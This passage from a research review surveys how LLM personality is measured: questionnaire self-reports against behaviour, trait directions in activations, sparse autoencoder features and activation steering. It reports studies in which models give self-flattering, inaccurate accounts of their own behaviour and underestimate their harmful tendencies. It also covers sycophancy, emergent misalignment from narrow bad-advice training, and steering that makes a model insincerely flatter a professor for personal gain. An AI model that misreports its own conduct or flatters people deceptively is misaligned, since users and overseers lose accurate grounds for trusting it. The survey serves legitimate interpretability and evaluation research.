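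The names of the language factors suggest more than the underlying word counts measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks as the most "responsible" model mostly because it is polite and often writes "we", but someone who knew only the factor's name would expect it to check its work and admit mistakes. Similarly, an agent may often write "not" and "no" because it is reporting missing files, not because it holds absolutist opinions. A person who knows only the names therefore could not use them to predict new behaviour. The factors can still show that a model's writing style has changed between versions, or that two models address their users differently. None of the six factors records what outcome a model was working towards, so they describe its working style but not its values or goals.

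### Choices in invented situations

Benchmark logs contain few moments when a model must choose between, say, honesty and advantage. *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents models with such choices in 3,200 short scenarios written by Claude Opus 4.6. The scenarios cover 20 behavioural patterns taken from human questionnaires on conscientiousness, risk-taking, compliance, honesty and impulsivity. Unlike Zhao and colleagues, the researchers chose their dimensions in advance.

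Each scenario offers two courses of action, both meant to be sensible. In one, six bags of groceries sit on the kitchen counter and floor, and the model can either leave things in the bags and rummage as needed or put them in order. The scenarios cover four kinds of interaction: the model chooses for itself, advises a user on daily life, advises a user on a task, or carries out a task. Each pattern has 40 scenarios in each kind of interaction, and a model's score is the percentage of its choices that favour the pattern. Its 20 scores form its profile.

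To test stability, the researchers split the scenarios for each pattern into random halves and correlated the two profiles. The average correlation was 0.933, or 0.963 after correction. A general preference for option B could explain these high correlations more simply than stable tendencies would. Option B was always the more careful course and option A the looser or riskier one, and in a later experiment the unmodified models chose A only 21.3% of the time.

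Suppose a model chose B 79% of the time regardless of the scenario. Because B counts as a high score on seven patterns and a low score on the other thirteen, the model would score about 79 on the seven and 21 on the thirteen. The variance between patterns would be about 0.075 and the sampling noise in each half about 0.008, so the expected correlation between halves would be 0.075 / 0.083 = 0.90. A preference for the letter B, or for caution in general, could therefore produce most of the reported stability. Swapping the order of the options in half of the scenarios would separate these two preferences.

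The differences between kinds of interaction are more informative. A model's profiles correlated at 0.89 between the two kinds of advice, but at only 0.63 between choosing for itself and carrying out tasks. A fixed preference for B would have given a correlation of about 0.95. On an average pattern, a model's highest and lowest scores across the four kinds of interaction differed by 23.4 percentage points. How a model chooses for itself is therefore only a rough guide to how it handles a user's task.

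Even the task scenarios measure a stated choice. The model chooses A or B, explains why and then does the task, but the score depends only on the letter. It could choose the careful approach, do the task carelessly and still be scored as careful.

### Self-reports against conduct

Zhao and colleagues found that their behavioural factors correlated only weakly with the models' answers to a Big Five questionnaire. If questionnaires measured the traits behind behaviour, models that report more of a trait should show more of it. The correlation was 0.07 between energetic behaviour and extraversion, 0.12 between planfulness and conscientiousness, and −0.20 between responsible language and agreeableness, where a positive correlation was expected. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.30 between questionnaire answers and behaviour in people.

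These results are weaker than they look. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 65 models, so the 95% interval around 0.07 runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.31 and just includes the human figure. The pairings are also questionable, since saying "let me check" is a poor measure of extraversion.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoided the second problem with a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times. Factor analysis of the answers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Each factor had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93, which means that answers to its items were very consistent with one another.

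Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five qualities, and three LLM judges rated all of them. The human and LLM ratings of the models correlated at 0.51 on average, which shows that observers could see real differences between the models. The models' self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

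Noise in the human ratings can't explain most of this gap. If a measure has reliability ρ, its expected correlation with anything else is at most √ρ. The ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so self-reports could have correlated with them at up to about 0.79, but the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40, or 71% of the possible maximum, although with only 25 models the interval included zero. Self-reported verbosity also hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12).

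Contreras also found a possible problem with using LLM judges to check personality scores. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. This might mean that models' self-reports and their ratings of one another both reflect a shared concept of a responsive assistant. However, the evidence that the two correlations differ is weak, because it comes from a single test with a p-value of 0.04.

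Liu and colleagues put questionnaire answers and scenario choices on scales from 0 to 100 and compared their levels instead of their rankings. The average gap was 22.7 points, and one pair in five differed by at least 40. A large gap can occur even when the correlation is high. If three models reported scores of 50, 60 and 70 and made the corresponding choice 20%, 30% and 40% of the time, each gap would be 30 points, but the self-reports would rank the models in the same order as their choices. A rating of 4 out of 5 also has no obvious equivalent in a percentage of choices.

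The largest gap, 47.5 points, was for acting rashly when upset, which models reported more often than they chose. The questionnaire for this trait runs from 1 for strong agreement to 4 for strong disagreement, so some models may have read the scale backwards. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a gap in the other direction for openness, with nine of 14 models making more open choices than their self-reports implied.

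### When a prompt changes the self-report

Another test is to tell a model to adopt a trait and see whether its answers and conduct change together. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, instructed 12 models to be agreeable and then measured sycophancy. Each model answered a moral dilemma with no agreed solution, then answered it again with a user's opposing opinion included. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy.

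The researchers used logistic regression to predict whether the agreeable persona was present. When the predictor was the questionnaire score for agreeableness, the coefficient was between about 3.6 and 4.4, depending on how they wrote the persona. At 3.6, an increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds by e^3.6, or about 37. When the predictor was sycophancy, the coefficient was between −0.05 and 0.32, and even 0.32 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A persona of strong self-control likewise changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking in a card game. Yang and colleagues found a milder difference of the same kind. In 12 of 14 models, persona prompts brought self-reports closer to the target than they brought decisions.

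Han and colleagues also tested whether questionnaire scores predict behaviour when a model has no special persona. They added tasks on social bias and on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. About 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but only 52% of those went in the direction found in people. Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3 235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, the only result clearly above chance.

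Their main analysis provides little evidence about differences between models, because they fitted a separate regression for each one. The data were 27 runs under three system prompts, three levels of randomness and three repetitions. The regressions therefore test whether a model becomes more sycophantic when its questionnaire answers happen to shift towards agreeableness. More agreeable models could still be more sycophantic than others, even if no single model shows this pattern across its own runs. The persona experiment is more persuasive, because the researchers changed the self-report deliberately and the behaviour barely changed in response.

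### Whether the measures have different targets

Self-reports and behavioural tests may measure different things, in which case a weak correlation between them needn't discredit either. The two also correlate weakly in people. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Self report and behavioral measures*, attribute part of this to laboratory tasks with too few trials, which give different results when repeated. This explanation works less well for models, because researchers can run them as often as they like. Zhao and colleagues kept only reliable features, and after Contreras corrected for unreliability, four of the five correlations still lay between −0.18 and 0.26.

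Questionnaires can be more accurate than behavioural tests. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that questionnaires predicted outcomes better than a behavioural task among students in low-income French schools. One explanation is that questionnaires cover typical conduct, while a task captures performance on one occasion. The card game and the moral dilemmas used by Han and colleagues could have the same weakness. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* adds that many behavioural tests for models use items that nobody has independently checked for a connection to the trait.

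These points weaken comparisons between a broad human trait and a single task. They apply less to Contreras, who used the same five qualities in the questionnaire and the ratings. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, matched self-reports to behaviour even more closely by measuring how often models did a specific thing in different situations, then asking the models to predict those rates. One of their nine evaluations recorded, for each exam subject, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. A model that knows its own tendencies should at least be able to predict in which subjects it gives way most.

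When models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way in any subject. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect some general information about how AI assistants behave, and little extra information about the particular model.

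On some evaluations, nearly all models found the same subjects difficult, so each model had few tendencies of its own to know about. On others, such as following a company's policies during customer service, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model, but predictions were still poor. The models saw only the opening of those long interactions, which made prediction harder. Asking about "you" did consistently lower the rates that models gave for harmful behaviours, by 15 percentage points compared with asking about AI agents in general. This resembles the preference for flattering answers in the questionnaire studies.

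The most plausible version of the "different targets" reply is that a questionnaire brings out a survey-taking persona. Contreras found that direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). The shifting profiles in Liu and colleagues' study also suggest that a model's apparent character depends on the kind of interaction. If so, a questionnaire may accurately describe how a model presents itself in questionnaires. Whatever the reason for the gap, a model's self-description is poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere, which is what users and developers usually want to know.

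Blandfort and Pawar tried to improve four models' predictions of their own behaviour by fine-tuning them on records of it. The models became better at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but the improvement did not generalise broadly to other evaluations or forms of question. Fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it.

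## Trait directions in a model's activations

A model's self-description is poor evidence of what it will do, so some researchers look for traits in its activations instead. They search for a trait direction, a vector along which activations differ between text that shows the trait and text that does not. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that models encode concepts such as honesty as directions in activation space. Andreas's small network fits the hypothesis, but researchers still have to find out whether such directions exist in full-sized models.

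### Finding a direction by contrast

The usual method compares two sets of texts. Runjin Chen and colleagues automated it in 2025, in *Persona Vectors*, so that a short description of a trait is enough to start the process. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed their approach to find a direction for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They described the trait as an emphasis on benefiting other people, often at some cost to the speaker.
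2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping coworkers.
3. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, which gave 500 answers.
4. An LLM judge rated the altruism of each answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less.
5. They ran the remaining answers through Qwen again and averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer.
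6. They subtracted the average for the non-altruistic answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

The last step is the difference-of-means formula:

v = (1/n) Σ a⁺ᵢ − (1/n) Σ a⁻ᵢ

Here a⁺ᵢ is the activation for the i-th answer that shows the trait, a⁻ᵢ is the activation for its counterpart, and n is the number of pairs. Each layer has its own v, and researchers usually choose one from the middle or later layers.

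Suppose that an activation had only two numbers. Three altruistic answers have the activations (3, 3), (4, 4) and (5, 2), so their mean is (4, 3). Three selfish answers have (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), with a mean of (1, 1). The trait direction is then

v = (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2).

To score a new answer, researchers project its activation onto v by multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. An answer at (3, 2) scores 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13. The point halfway between the two means, (2.5, 2), scores 11.5. The new answer scores higher, so it falls on the altruistic side. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations as it generates text.

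The method is easy to scale, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits, with 2,400 responses for each side of each contrast. Filtering the responses matters because models don't always follow the instructions. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required each response to score at least 50 out of 100 for coherence.

### How many texts a direction needs

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, measured how quickly a direction stabilises as the number of texts grows. They chose 1,036 pairs of opposites, including the poles of the Big Five. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 matched stories per pole, in five languages and ten genres. Matched stories began from the same setup but differed in the trait.

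The researchers measured how well a direction detects a trait by its AUROC, the probability that a random story from one pole of the trait scores higher than one from the other. They compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. With only eight stories per pole, the median AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.93 in three models. But directions extracted from two separate sets of that size had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees. With 128 stories the cosine rose above 0.9, and for two halves of the full set it was 0.994. Very different directions can therefore detect the same trait, so accurate detection does not show that researchers have found the one direction the model uses.

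The directions also worked on languages, genres and story-writing models that the researchers had left out of the extraction, with median AUROCs of at least 0.993. To test the directions on real text, the researchers searched 128,000 chatbot exchanges and 128,000 web passages, and found at least one genuine example of every concept among the highest-scoring texts. This test is lenient because it does not measure how often a direction misses a trait or flags text that lacks it.

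### A map of 385 traits

Some trait directions lie close together, and others point in opposite ways. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compares how these directions are arranged in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct with the structure of human judgements, using 385 scales such as cowardly–brave.

The human data come from an online quiz with 77.4 million ratings of 2,125 fictional characters. After removing unreliable ratings and unsuitable scales, such as those for height or nationality, the researchers calculated each character's average rating on each scale. They correlated every pair of scales across 2,000 characters. If people tend to rate the same characters as brave and as loyal, those two scales are highly correlated. The human matrix is the table of these correlations. It is very stable, with matrices from random halves of the quiz sessions agreeing at 0.998.

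To build the model's matrix, the researchers extracted a direction for each scale. They told Qwen to respond to an everyday scenario as a character with an extreme rating on the scale, such as Petyr Baelish, "known for being cunning". Five characters, ten scenarios and three attempts gave 150 responses for each end of the scale, or pole. An LLM judge discarded responses that did not clearly show the intended pole. When people checked a sample, 79% of the responses that passed the filter matched the intended pole, 15% were ambiguous and 6% matched the opposite pole. The researchers averaged each pole's activations at layer 20 of 28, subtracted one average from the other, and correlated every pair of the resulting directions.

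Each of the 73,920 pairs of scales had one correlation in the human matrix and another in the model's. The correlation between these two lists, called the Mantel statistic, was 0.77, so the human matrix accounts for about 59% of the variance in the model's. When the researchers shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, no shuffle came close to 0.77. Synonyms could inflate the match, because words such as "kind" and "caring" would be close together in any model that represents their similar meanings. Leaving out pairs within clusters of near-synonyms reduced the correlation only to 0.71. The match was closest for scales with clear behavioural signs, such as empath–psychopath, and nearly absent for Coke–Pepsi.

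A principal component analysis of the directions found two dominant axes. The larger explains 37% of the variance and separates knowledgeable and precise traits from ignorant and vague ones. The second explains 22% and separates warm and friendly traits from cold and cruel ones. In 1968, Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues found similar intellectual and social axes in people's judgements of trait words. The two axes don't fully describe the traits, since explaining 90% of the variance takes 21 components.

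The character names may make this result partly circular. The researchers chose the characters by their human ratings, so two scales that people treat as similar will often share characters, and their directions could then be similar because Qwen was playing the same characters. To check this, the researchers repeated the extraction with trait words alone. On the 220 scales where both methods worked, the match was 0.64 without names and 0.78 with names and trait words together. Most of the agreement therefore remains without names, although shared characters may explain part of the difference. The comparison also leaves out some of the most morally loaded scales, because without a character to play, Qwen produced too few usable responses for the harmful pole on 18 of 54 such scales.

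Finally, the researchers tested the directions on quoted dialogue from 256 characters not used to extract them. They averaged Qwen's activations over each character's lines and correlated this average with each of the 385 directions to predict a personality profile. The median correlation between predicted and human-rated profiles was 0.33, and 95% of the correlations were positive. This success is modest, and some of it might arise because a single profile roughly fits most characters. The researchers' significance test shuffled the traits, so it would not detect this problem. Comparing each prediction with the human ratings of other characters would show whether the predictions are specific to each character.

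The directions seem to respond to how a character talks. Little John's blunt lines led to a cold, self-interested profile, though people rate him as a warm companion, and Aladdin's clever talk made him seem studious. If Qwen's profiles had been based only on famous characters' reputations, they should not have contained these mistakes.

### Whose personality the map describes

Like the dimensions Suh and colleagues found, this map shows what a model has learned about judging characters but little about the model's own personality. Qwen was playing a role in every response used to build the matrix, so the matrix leaves out Qwen's default behaviour.

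The Big Five traits seem to be related to one another in similar ways across models. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) extracted directions for the five traits from four models and compared how the traits were related in each. The patterns correlated at 0.90 to 0.99 between models. This is limited evidence, because five traits give only ten relations to compare. If models do share this structure, it cannot explain how their personalities differ.

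The map might appear even if the model has no concept of personality. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that, in mathematics, word statistics from the same texts capture the structure that such vectors reflect. Brave and loyal characters may use similar words, which would make their average activations similar. Researchers could test this by building a third matrix from word counts in Qwen's responses and checking how well it matches the human one.

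To learn about a model's own character, researchers need to measure where it falls on a trait direction when nobody has told it to play a role. Sun and Zhang did this for altruism. In economic games, Qwen's answers without any instruction projected about as low on the altruism direction as its answers under instructions to be selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that Qwen may be self-interested by default, or that the direction may measure the presence of altruism without distinguishing selfishness from indifference. They also extracted a separate direction for expecting altruism from other players. Steering along it changed Qwen's predictions about others more than steering along the original direction did. Qwen's representations of its own conduct and of other people's are therefore partly distinct, so it may be possible to study the former separately.

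### Probes trained on trait scores

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, used graded trait scores, whereas difference of means treats a trait as present or absent. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and explain its answers. They used the answers to score each character on the five traits and the explanations as a description of the character. Llama then answered ten general questions as each character described, while the researchers recorded its activations.

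For each trait, they averaged the activations of characters with the same score and fitted a linear probe:

s = wᵀa + b + e

Here s is the trait score, a is the average activation, b is a constant and e is the error. The weights w form the trait direction. With ten items rated from 1 to 5, a trait has at most 41 possible totals, so the probe must learn 8,192 weights from at most 41 averaged activations. Many different sets of weights would fit such data perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence for any one of them.

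The test on new material is more persuasive. When the researchers prompted Llama with adjectives that psychologists associate with high or low levels of each trait, the directions cleanly separated the high adjectives from the low ones, especially in the middle and later layers. Directions for different traits overlapped little, but this is weak evidence that Llama represents the traits independently, because random directions in such a large space are also almost at right angles. The directions for one trait were reasonably similar whether the researchers took activations from the prompt or the response, which is more informative.

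Frising and Balcells also extracted the direction along which the activations varied most (the first principal component), without using the trait scores. It was almost perpendicular to the trait directions. The largest source of variation in a model's activations therefore need not be a personality trait, and researchers can mislabel a principal component if they name it too quickly.

The trait scores came from Llama, so the probes locate Llama's own judgements of the characters. Using human ratings instead would remove this circularity, and the online quiz that supplied the characters also supplied the human ratings for the 385-trait map.

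Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, extended the search to political and ethical views. They gave three models statements that either matched a persona or did not, and found large differences in activations only in the final third of the layers. In Llama 3, the political personas had the most activations not shared with other personas, while ethical positions such as utilitarianism and moral nihilism had more overlap. Because the models only read statements describing these views, the findings also concern what models know about values and don't show which values they act on.

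### Features from sparse autoencoders

Instead of starting from a trait, researchers can break activations down into many small features and then ask which ones relate to it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a feature's direction, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any given text. In *Exploring the Personality Traits of LLMs through Latent Features Steering*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used these features for background characteristics such as wealth and education. They used contrastive vectors for traits such as assertiveness, partly because they thought no single feature defined a trait like agreeableness.

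In *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, Courtis and Hu (2026) looked for combinations of features that could steer a model's personality. They used an existing autoencoder with 32,768 features for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each Big Five trait, they ranked the features by the difference in their average activation between high-trait and low-trait prompts. They then searched for the number of features and the steering strength that best balanced trait expression against accuracy on a general knowledge test.

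LLM judges and people compared steered texts with unsteered ones. A trial counted as correct if, in over 80% of its comparisons, they judged that the steered text showed more of the trait.

| Trait | Correct trials, LLM judges | Correct trials, people |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

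The best setting for extraversion used 13 features, while the best for conscientiousness used 39. Openness used 25 features just to raise the trait. Courtis and Hu suggest that extraversion has a compact representation and openness a widely distributed one. The evidence for openness is thin, because their initial search stopped at 25 features and the resulting texts were the hardest to recognise.

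A feature that responds to a trait in text may have little effect on whether the model shows that trait, so detection and effect on behaviour need separate tests. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) gave a model pairs of sentences with the same background and structure but opposite behaviour, such as extraverted and introverted reactions. They selected features that were active much more often for one side than the other. When they adjusted these features, some had little effect, so they kept only those that steadily shifted the model's answers.

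### When a direction carries more than the trait

If a trait involves many features, a difference of means will mix them with anything else that distinguishes the two sets of texts. In the two-number example, suppose the first number tracks generosity and the second tracks the length of an answer. The generous answers were longer, so the direction (3, 2) partly measures length. A long, selfish answer at (1, 5) scores 1 × 3 + 5 × 2 = 13, the same as the generous answer at (3, 2).

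*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) separated the components mixed together in steering vectors by training a sparse autoencoder on the differences between paired activations. One vector, made by contrasting unsafe responses with safe ones, also contained components related to refusing requests. Removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

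*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) used a stricter control, keeping the text identical. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same response after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that described the same speaker as cautious, so the response's wording could not explain the difference in activations. Nadaf summarised the differences in each of four subject areas, including code and sport, by a small set of directions. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sets for different areas overlapped at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random sets.

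Nadaf then used the same method to extract directions for style and topic. The shared persona directions overlapped with the style directions at 0.18 and with the topic directions at 0.10, so they mostly capture something other than style or topic. However, the model could still attend to the words of the prompt, so the directions may partly represent the fact that it had read the word "reckless".

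### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a clean contrast does not guarantee a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many vectors can have the same effect on a model's output. For a small amount of steering α, the output scores for the next token are approximately

o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the output without steering and J, the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. If some vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv. Adding u changes the vector and leaves the output alone. Suppose that in the two-number example only the first number affects the output. Steering with (3, 2), (3, 0) or (3, −7) would then have the same effect, although the vectors point in very different directions. Someone who saw only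 the output could not tell which one the model uses.

The algebra is correct for a single prompt, but J changes from prompt to prompt. If the output depends on the first number for one prompt and on the second for another, every nonzero vector affects the output for at least one of them. The argument therefore proves less about vectors that must work across many prompts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, including politeness and agreeableness. They added random vectors at right angles to each trait direction and measured the change in trait scores with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was about 0.12 in one model and 0.13 in the other, below the 0.2 cutoff under which they treat effects as negligible. They also compared each contrastive vector with the leading principal component of the activations.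 The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects on trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25.

These experiments don't show that the vectors produce identical outputs. When the researchers compared next-token scores, adding a random vector of the same length as the trait direction changed them 54% to 105% as much as steering did, whereas a vector with no effect would have barely changed them. Matching trait scores could also mean that neither vector affected the trait much, especially for the principal components, because their sign is arbitrary and some of them should have pushed the trait in the wrong direction. In another experiment, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The researchers attribute this to variable classifier scores, but d already divides by that variability.

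Similar trait scores still do not show that two vectors are the same, or that either is the model's own representation of the trait. The eight-story directions that Scherbakov and colleagues extracted support a parallel conclusion about detection.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

Researchers can rule out many candidate directions by testing them on cases where their results should differ. A direction that partly measures length will fail on short altruistic answers and long selfish ones. Using identical responses rules out wording as an explanation, and a comparison with word counts shows whether the activations add information that the counts lack. Using prompts on many subjects also helps with non-identifiability, because a vector that has no effect on one prompt may have an effect on another.

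Removing a direction can provide evidence about how a model ordinarily produces a behaviour, which adding the direction cannot. If the behaviour disappears when researchers remove the direction but remains when they remove random ones, the model was probably relying on that direction. Nadaf ran both tests while training on narrow sets of bad advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Removing the persona directions throughout training prevented this wider misbehaviour, while removing random directions did not. However, removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so they carried more than a general persona.

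A direction that passes these tests could still describe only the characters a model can play. To connect it with the model's own traits, researchers would have to project many models' ordinary responses, given without trait instructions, onto such directions and check whether the projections predict how those models act in other tasks. Each model has its own activation space, so the projections are not directly comparable between models. Researchers would first need a common scale, such as one based on each model's responses to the same high-trait and low-trait instructions.

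## Steering a model along a trait direction

To steer a model along a trait direction, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it processes text:

h ← h + c v

Here h is the activation at one token, v is the trait direction and c is the strength. A positive c should strengthen the trait and a negative c should weaken it. Suppose again that the average activation is (4, 3) for altruistic answers and (1, 1) for selfish ones, so that v = (3, 2). With c = 1, steering moves the selfish average onto the altruistic one. With c = 2, it moves the selfish average to (7, 5), which is further along v than any answer used to find the direction.

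### Layer, strength and tokens

Researchers usually choose the layer by trial and error. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They applied the vectors at the same strength to each of five layers of Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The average trait score was 71 out of 100 at layer 20 and between 50 and 57 at the other four. Liu and colleagues, who took directions from their everyday scenarios, controlled the same model best at layer 11. The two teams used different directions, and one scored open answers while the other counted choices between two options. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

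The choice of which tokens to steer also matters. Liu and colleagues steer the model both while it processes the prompt and while it generates the response, so steering can affect how the model interprets the situation. Feng and colleagues steer only during generation.

A value of c means little by itself, because activations are much larger in some models than in others. Liu and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1, and their chosen positive strengths ranged from 3 in Llama 3.1 8B to 160 in Gemma 2 9B. Strong control meant pushing each model between 2.1 and 4.1 times the average distance between the two ends of a behaviour, such as organised and disorganised text.

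If the push is too large, the model repeats itself or stops answering in the requested format, probably because the later layers learned to process activations within a certain range and a point like (7, 5) falls outside it. Unreadable answers can also be mistaken for successful steering. Suppose a model picks the looser of two options 30% of the time, and a strong negative push makes half of its answers unreadable. The looser option's share will probably fall, even if the model's preference hasn't changed.

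To prevent this, Liu and colleagues rejected any range of steering strengths in which more than about 1% of answers were unreadable. They also rejected a range if more than 5% of the texts at either end of it were repetitive, with fewer than a quarter of their words distinct. Another precaution is activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation leaves its usual range along a direction.

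### What a dose-response curve must show

A dose-response curve plots the trait score against the steering strength c. To count as an interpretable control, a direction should change the model in a way that can be predicted from its name and c. The score should rise steadily with c while the text stays coherent, and fall below its unsteered level when c is negative. A random direction of the same length should change the score much less, and scores for unrelated traits should stay roughly the same.

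Feng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score steered answers from 0 to 100. On a sample of 200 answers, its ratings correlated at 0.91 with the average of three human experts, who did not know the strengths. Five of the ten vectors show how much the curves differ:

| Vector | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
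| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing vector's effect changes fairly gradually with strength, while most of the careless vector's effect comes between strengths 0 and 1. In a separate test based on a Big Five questionnaire, Feng and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between strength and trait score for most vectors, and they describe the relation as linear. Correlation is a weak test of linearity, because even the careless scores in the table correlate with strength at 0.93.

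Liu and colleagues steered seven models on 20 behaviours. The looser or riskier option's share of choices was 9.6% at the negative strength, 21.3% without steering and 82.7% at the positive strength. The directions came from situations in which a model chose for itself, but they worked nearly as well when it carried out a user's task. The study also tested random directions as a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the negative and positive strengths was about 78 percentage points with the trait direction and 9 with random ones, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain most of the change.

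Directions for other behaviours did change the model's choices, however. When the researchers steered along a direction almost at right angles to the correct one, the gap was still 43 points on average. In one scenario about scattered recipes, steering towards disorganisation made the model leave them as they were, on the grounds that filing them was unnecessary. Steering towards sensation seeking led to the same choice, but the model described searching for the recipes as a treasure hunt. A curve based on choices alone would not distinguish the two traits. Since every direction pointed from a careful option to a looser one, they may also share an effect on caution that the angles between them don't show.

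### Directions from reasons and directions from answers

Liu and colleagues built two versions of each of their directions, which they call Behavioral Mode Axes. For every behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 40 pairs of opposing responses to a situation. Each response contained an action and a private reason for finding it attractive. The action could not include an explanation, and the reason could not describe the planned output. The researchers averaged the activations over the reasons to get one version and over the actions to get the other. The two versions had an average cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

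Both versions of the direction made Llama 3.1 8B choose to leave six bags of groceries unpacked. With the direction derived from the reasons, the model's explanation was that it liked being spontaneous and taking out ingredients as it cooked, whereas with the direction derived from the actions, it was that it was "not really in the mood" to unpack. Liu and colleagues call this second result trait drift, because the model makes the expected choice but expresses a different trait.

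The results for insincerity were similar. Steering with the reason-based direction made the model praise a professor's paper and say it was doing so to get a recommendation letter. With the action-based direction, the model promised honest feedback and then flattered the professor lavishly, with no sign of wanting anything in return.

Drift is likely because an action usually fits several motives. Someone might leave groceries in their bags to stay flexible or to save effort. A direction averaged over such actions will pick up both motives, along with the tone and format of the answers. Liu and colleagues checked this with a sparse autoencoder. For disorganisation, the reason-based direction matched a feature for improvisation, while the action-based direction matched a feature for remarks like "I don't care".

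This comparison is somewhat biased towards the reason-based directions. They come from text that states a motive, so the steered model's output would be expected to include that motive too, even if it isn't why the model made the choice. The evidence for drift is also mainly paired examples. A stronger test would use tasks on which a flexible worker and a lazy one behave differently, such as a job that needs both improvisation and a lot of effort.

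### A map of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, asked which traits steering can move at all. They tested Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on 53 traits, at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 0 to 100. A trait's baseline is its average score without steering. Its gain is the change in score between strengths 0 and 2.5, averaged over the layers tested. They sorted the traits as follows:

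- *Natural*: the baseline is at least 70 and the gain is at most 10.
- *Steerable*: the baseline is below 70, the gain is at least 10, and the score trends upwards with strength in at least one layer.
- *Intractable*: the baseline is below 70 and the gain is at most 10, or the method gives no usable signal, for instance because the model refuses to write the examples.

| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
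|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and character (19) | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
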